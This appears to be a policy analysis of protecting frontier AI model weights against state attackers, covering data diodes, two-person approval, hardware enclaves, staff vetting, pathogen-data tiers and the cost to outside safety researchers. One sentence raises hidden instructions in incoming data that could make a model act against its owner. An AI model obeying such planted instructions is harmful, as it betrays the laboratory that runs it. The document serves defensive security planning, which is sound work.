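One-way links limit what an attacker can do after getting a program inside, perhaps through a doctored update. A data diode is a link that physically carries signals in only one direction, such as an optical fibre with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. The planted program can't send data out over an inward link, and the attacker can't send it commands over an outward one. But a model that answers questions needs a link in each direction, and together these allow two-way communication. An outward diode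 also needs a cap on outgoing data, because a model can leave through it as fast as through an ordinary cable.

Two-person approval guards against a single recruited employee. The SL5 draft calls for it for sensitive operations on the weights and on the keys that protect them, for example by splitting a key so that neither half works alone. If a state has recruited one of ten custodians, that custodian must recruit or fool a second, and rotating the pairs stops him from choosing his partner. Fooling a partner may be easy if colleagues sign whatever appears on the screen.

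The rule also takes a lot of staff, because the drafters want two cleared people in the protected rooms at all times. That comes to 17,520 hours a year, or about ten full-time people working 1,800 hours each, and a hostile state could try to recruit any of them.

A hardware enclave encrypts data while it is in use to protect it from an administrator who controls the server. The SL5 draft proposes that each AI chip block the server from its memory and refuse unsigned code. Commercial chips still fall short. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation depends on the server's main processor, and the vendors don't promise to resist physical attacks. Even if a chip runs only signed code, an attacker might copy the weights by running approved operations in a particular order. To prevent this, the draft suggests that the chip's firmware could check the order of operations, or engineers could combine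 operations into larger blocks and verify each block as a whole.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this kind of encryption was the next big step for protecting weights, though in 2024 it wasn't ready for everyday use. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND study, has since published design guidance with Anthropic under its former name, Pattern Labs. The guidance treats confidential data and confidential models separately. A system that hides customers' prompts from the operator may not hide the weights, so a buyer should ask which of the two a product covers.

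Supply-chain checks guard against doctored hardware. Under the SL5 draft, a laboratory keeps an inventory of its suppliers, inspects critical hardware with methods such as X-rays, and tests a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. Sampling works better against widespread tampering than against a targeted attack. If ten chips in a delivery of 1,000 are doctored, testing 50 at random finds at least one about 40% of the time, if the test can recognise the tampering. If a state has doctored only one, the chance is 5%. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends that the US Department of Commerce map the supply chains of AI data centres and discourage the use of parts from China, which no laboratory could do alone.

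The drafters also treat incoming data as a supply-chain risk, because hidden instructions in a text could make a model act against its owner. They want staff to hold all outside data in a separate area until it passes screening, but concede that no available screening is good enough against a sophisticated attacker. An outside researcher's test questions would have to go through the same process.

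Staff vetting guards against planted or recruited employees. The draft has five sensitivity levels. All staff fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for American government clearances, and the company also interviews staff at the top two levels and their referees. Staff at the third level report foreign contacts, those at the fourth give notice of travel, and those at the fifth accept restrictions after they leave. The company repeats its checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

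The drafters doubt that a private employer can do this well enough without government help. They also ask whether a laboratory's own security chief can give real assurance by certifying its buildings, as the draft allows. The chief would be inspecting their own employer, without the outside review that government accreditation provides.

### RAND's data centre for running models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents SL5 facilities that could be built now with proven technologies. RAND had called SL5 impossible in 2024, but that study also covered training, research and public services, while the new design only runs models that are already trained.

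The design splits the facility into strictly separate parts and joins them with data diodes. Engineers then use formal methods (mathematical proof) to show that the critical components and the protocols between the parts behave as specified. Such proofs are practical for a small program that rarely changes. RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next steps, so the claim that the facility would withstand a state is about a design that has not yet been built.

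Fixed software would rule out most research on how a model works, because a researcher can't finalize her code in advance. She could still send questions and read answers, but an enclave for weights was supposed to offer deeper access than that. The design with the strongest case for meeting SL5 today would therefore be the least useful to her.

### Pathogen data, a case in between

Some data about dangerous viruses falls between patient records and model weights, because it suits an enclave but a hostile state might want it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels of protection for new data of this kind, because AI models trained on it might help someone design a pandemic virus.

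They have some evidence that the data matters. The developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left viral data out of training, and the models did worse on viral tasks. When a team including some of the paper's authors trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, it became better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity.

| Level | Data that could teach a model about | Access | Main protections added |
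|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything else, which is most biology | Open | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses of animals, plants and fungi | Managed | Logs, alarms for unusual use, download limits |
| 2 | How animal viruses spread between species | Accredited identity | Hardware keys, hidden marks that trace a leak |
| 3 | How human viruses spread, cause illness and evade treatment | Approved use | Enclave, encryption while in use, decoy records, checks on typing patterns |
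| 4 | Changes that make a potential pandemic virus worse | Screened in advance | Enclave, face recognition, records of where data came from |

The levels rank data by how dangerous it is rather than by the strength of the attackers, and only the top two include enclaves. The paper mentions hacked accounts and employees who download files before leaving, but it doesn't specify which attackers each level should stop. Face recognition would stop a criminal with a stolen password. Of the measures in the table, only encrypting data while it is in use is aimed at a dishonest administrator, and Bloomfield and colleagues warn that hiding data durably while researchers work on it may be "very difficult or impossible". None of the levels includes a shielded building or two-person approval.

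A laboratory could borrow the graded levels for its models, but it would have to name an attacker for each level. Under the proposal, if someone trains a model on highly hazardous data inside an enclave, the raw weights may not leave. The enclave then has to hold weights as well as data, and it faces attackers who want the weights.

### What the additions cost researchers

Few figures exist for how much protection against states slows researchers. RAND's experts gave widely differing estimates of the loss in productivity, and disagreed most about the measures they expected to reduce it most. Anthropic's trials of isolated environments may eventually provide some measurements. Until then, a rough calculation shows where researchers lose time.

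Suppose the chemistry team needs to run 100 experiments on the model, each depending on the one before. Working interactively at 20 a day, the team finishes in a week. If each experiment needs a new script, and staff take one working day to test and sign each script, the same experiments take 100 working days, or nearly five months.

Most experiments are variations on earlier ones, though. If engineers provide a signed tool that lets researchers choose the layer, the prompts and the statistic, perhaps 90 of the 100 experiments need only new settings. The other ten wait a day each, and the whole series takes about three weeks. The tool adds a security risk, because the outputs of many permitted runs might together be enough to copy part of the weights. The cap on outgoing data limits how much could be copied this way.

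Outsiders lose access as well as time. Under the SL5 draft, anyone without the highest clearance needs a cleared escort at all times in the protected rooms. If two custodians are present, a five-day visit takes 80 hours of their combined time, so a laboratory will admit few visitors.

Some researchers are likely to be excluded because of their nationality. The draft doesn't ban foreigners, and its drafters haven't decided how to screen people who aren't American citizens. But background checks work best when the employer can get a person's records, and if laboratories turn to government clearances, the United States normally grants those only to its citizens. Excluding a British government evaluator from an American laboratory, for example, would remove one of the few outside checks on the company.

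Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that protecting AI know-how from the strongest states could restrict staff's remote work, travel and communication, and could take years to prepare. California and Illinois law may also limit how closely employers can monitor staff, which the SL5 drafters list as an open question.

Enclaves already delay researchers' access to data. Bloomfield and colleagues report that committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide on requests for genetic data, and that scientists find some decisions arbitrary and nearly impossible to appeal. They propose guaranteed deadlines, appeals to a neutral body, and lifting the restrictions on a pathogen during a serious outbreak. The first two would also suit model weights, since a laboratory that decides who may examine its model has a stake in the decision.

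Arenas and colleagues warn that heavy rules provoke breaches through workarounds, but this applies differently to model weights. If the isolated room works as designed, staff cannot take a terabyte of weights home to meet a deadline. Frustrated staff are more likely to press for exceptions or keep activations and notes on an ordinary server. Researchers may also stay away altogether, leaving fewer people to study the safety of the riskiest models.

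### Four ways to arrange access

A laboratory could put every model in one strict environment. Nobody would then have to judge which models are dangerous, and thieves couldn't look for a copy with weaker protection. RAND stresses that a single less secure copy undoes the protection of the rest. But every researcher would have to work under the same restrictions, even those studying a model equivalent to one anyone can download. Once researchers notice this, they stop taking the rules seriously.

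A laboratory could set tiers by capability, as RAND's levels allow and Bloomfield and colleagues do for data. Restrictions on researchers then increase with the danger, and researchers can see why a rule applies. But a laboratory learns what a model can do by training and testing it, and by then the weights have existed for weeks or months at the lower level. Moving them to a more secure building doesn't recover a copy that somebody has already taken. A laboratory that uses tiers should therefore start each new model at the highest tier the laboratory can run, and move it down after testing.

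A third option is to let outsiders study only older or smaller models through the enclave. A thief gains less from these, and many research methods carry over from one model to the next. However, researchers don't need the enclave if an open model is just as good, so this option is useful for models that are better than any open model but no longer the laboratory's best. Evaluators can't use it to determine whether the newest model is safe to release, which is the question that matters most to them.

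Evaluators could also work inside the laboratory, on the same systems as its staff. This gives them quick, deep access to the newest model without a remote connection or an export channel for outsiders. Because it also makes them insiders, the laboratory must vet them as strictly as its own employees. The laboratory chooses which evaluators to admit and can remove them, so their independence depends on a contract that protects their right to publish findings it dislikes.

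### Whether laboratories need SL5 soon

Supporters of SL5 argue that time is short. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that, on the present path, AI will probably automate its own research before any laboratory reaches SL5. By then a stolen model would be far more valuable. The SL5 draft, written by members of the same group, aims for readiness by 2028 or 2029 and notes that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028, so the protection may come too late even if the plan stays on schedule. Shielded buildings take years to build, and chip designers must include security features before they finalise a design.

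IFP, an American think tank, published a proposal by a writer who had worked on RAND's 2024 study. The writer argues that the market won't pay for protection against states, because companies bear only a fraction of the harm from a theft and the first to spend heavily on security falls behind its competitors. The proposal recommends small government pilots that run models but don't train them, followed by full-scale facilities costing tens of billions of dollars. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) includes state attackers and sophisticated insiders in the threat model for frontier data centres. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from the American standards agency NIST, provides a gap analysis and basic recommendations.

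Some experts whom RAND interviewed thought that nothing would stop a top-priority state operation. If they are right, SL5 would only delay such an operation, at enormous expense. A separate objection, from safety research, is more serious for an enclave. SL5 rules make exploratory work slow for insiders and nearly impossible for outsiders, just when the models become dangerous enough to need it. As a result, few people might understand how a laboratory's well-guarded models behave.

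The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Most of SL5's burden on researchers begins when a laboratory activates it, whereas ordering chips, building rooms and setting up a vetting office cost money but hardly slow experiments. The task force's stated aim is to let laboratories activate SL5 within three to six months of choosing to, and people who object to working under SL5 every day could still support that. The plan is weakest before activation, because a state that expects SL5 to block its attacks later has a reason to attack sooner.

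### A worked choice for one laboratory

A hypothetical laboratory has three models of 1 TB each. Last year's is no better than an open model that anyone can download. The current one runs a public chat service. The newest is unreleased, and internal tests suggest that it could give real help with chemical weapons. The chemistry team wants access to all three. Comer and Young (2026), in *Applying STPA*, used a hazard-analysis method to plan a data centre that could withstand a state, and found that considering security together with users' needs settled debates about it. So the laboratory begins by asking what the team needs to do with each model.

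| Model | Attacker the laboratory plans to stop | Access for outside researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's | A single capable hacker (OC2) | Ordinary enclave with interactive coding |
| Current | Criminal gangs and lone insiders (OC3) | Remote enclave with signed tools and readable results |
| Newest | Standard state operations (OC4) | Escorted visits to an isolated room |

Strict rules for last year's model would protect only what a thief could already get for free. The team can skip the enclave and use the open model instead.

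Stealing the current model's weights from the research enclave should be at least as hard as stealing them from the chat service. There is little point in making it much harder, because a state would first attack the servers that answer customers. Those servers also hold the weights, and they send out far too much data for a tight cap on outgoing traffic.

The newest model has no customers, so the laboratory can keep it on an isolated network with a hardware cap of about 30 MB a day. The team does its 100 exploratory experiments on the open model in a week and turns the best ideas into ten scripts. Staff take two weeks to test and sign them, and two researchers then visit for a week. The project takes four weeks instead of five months. If the newest model does something the open one never did, the ten scripts may not show why, so the laboratory should book a second visit in advance.

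One member of the team is a citizen of a country whose records the laboratory can't check. He can write scripts on the open model and study the released tables without entering the room, so the team keeps his expertise, but he can't explore what is in the room himself.

The laboratory should still ask whether the visit is worth the risk. Let *d* be the chance that the visit leads to a theft, and *q* the chance that the visitors find a danger that the laboratory's staff missed and would have released. If *T* is the harm from a theft and *H* the harm from releasing the model with that danger unnoticed, the visit is worthwhile when

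*q* × *H* > *d* × *T*

If, for illustration, *q* is 10% and *d* is 0.5%, the visit makes sense unless a theft would do more than 20 times as much harm as the flawed release. An outside body should estimate *q*, because the laboratory would have to guess how much its own staff overlook.

The laboratory should also state publicly that it does not expect to stop OC5, and should immediately order equipment that takes years to obtain, such as shielded rooms and chips with the security features that current ones lack. If its next model can do most AI research unaided, the outside team's visits should stop until that equipment arrives. In the meantime, the team would write the tests, the laboratory's staff would run them, and the team would have to trust results it had not seen being produced.
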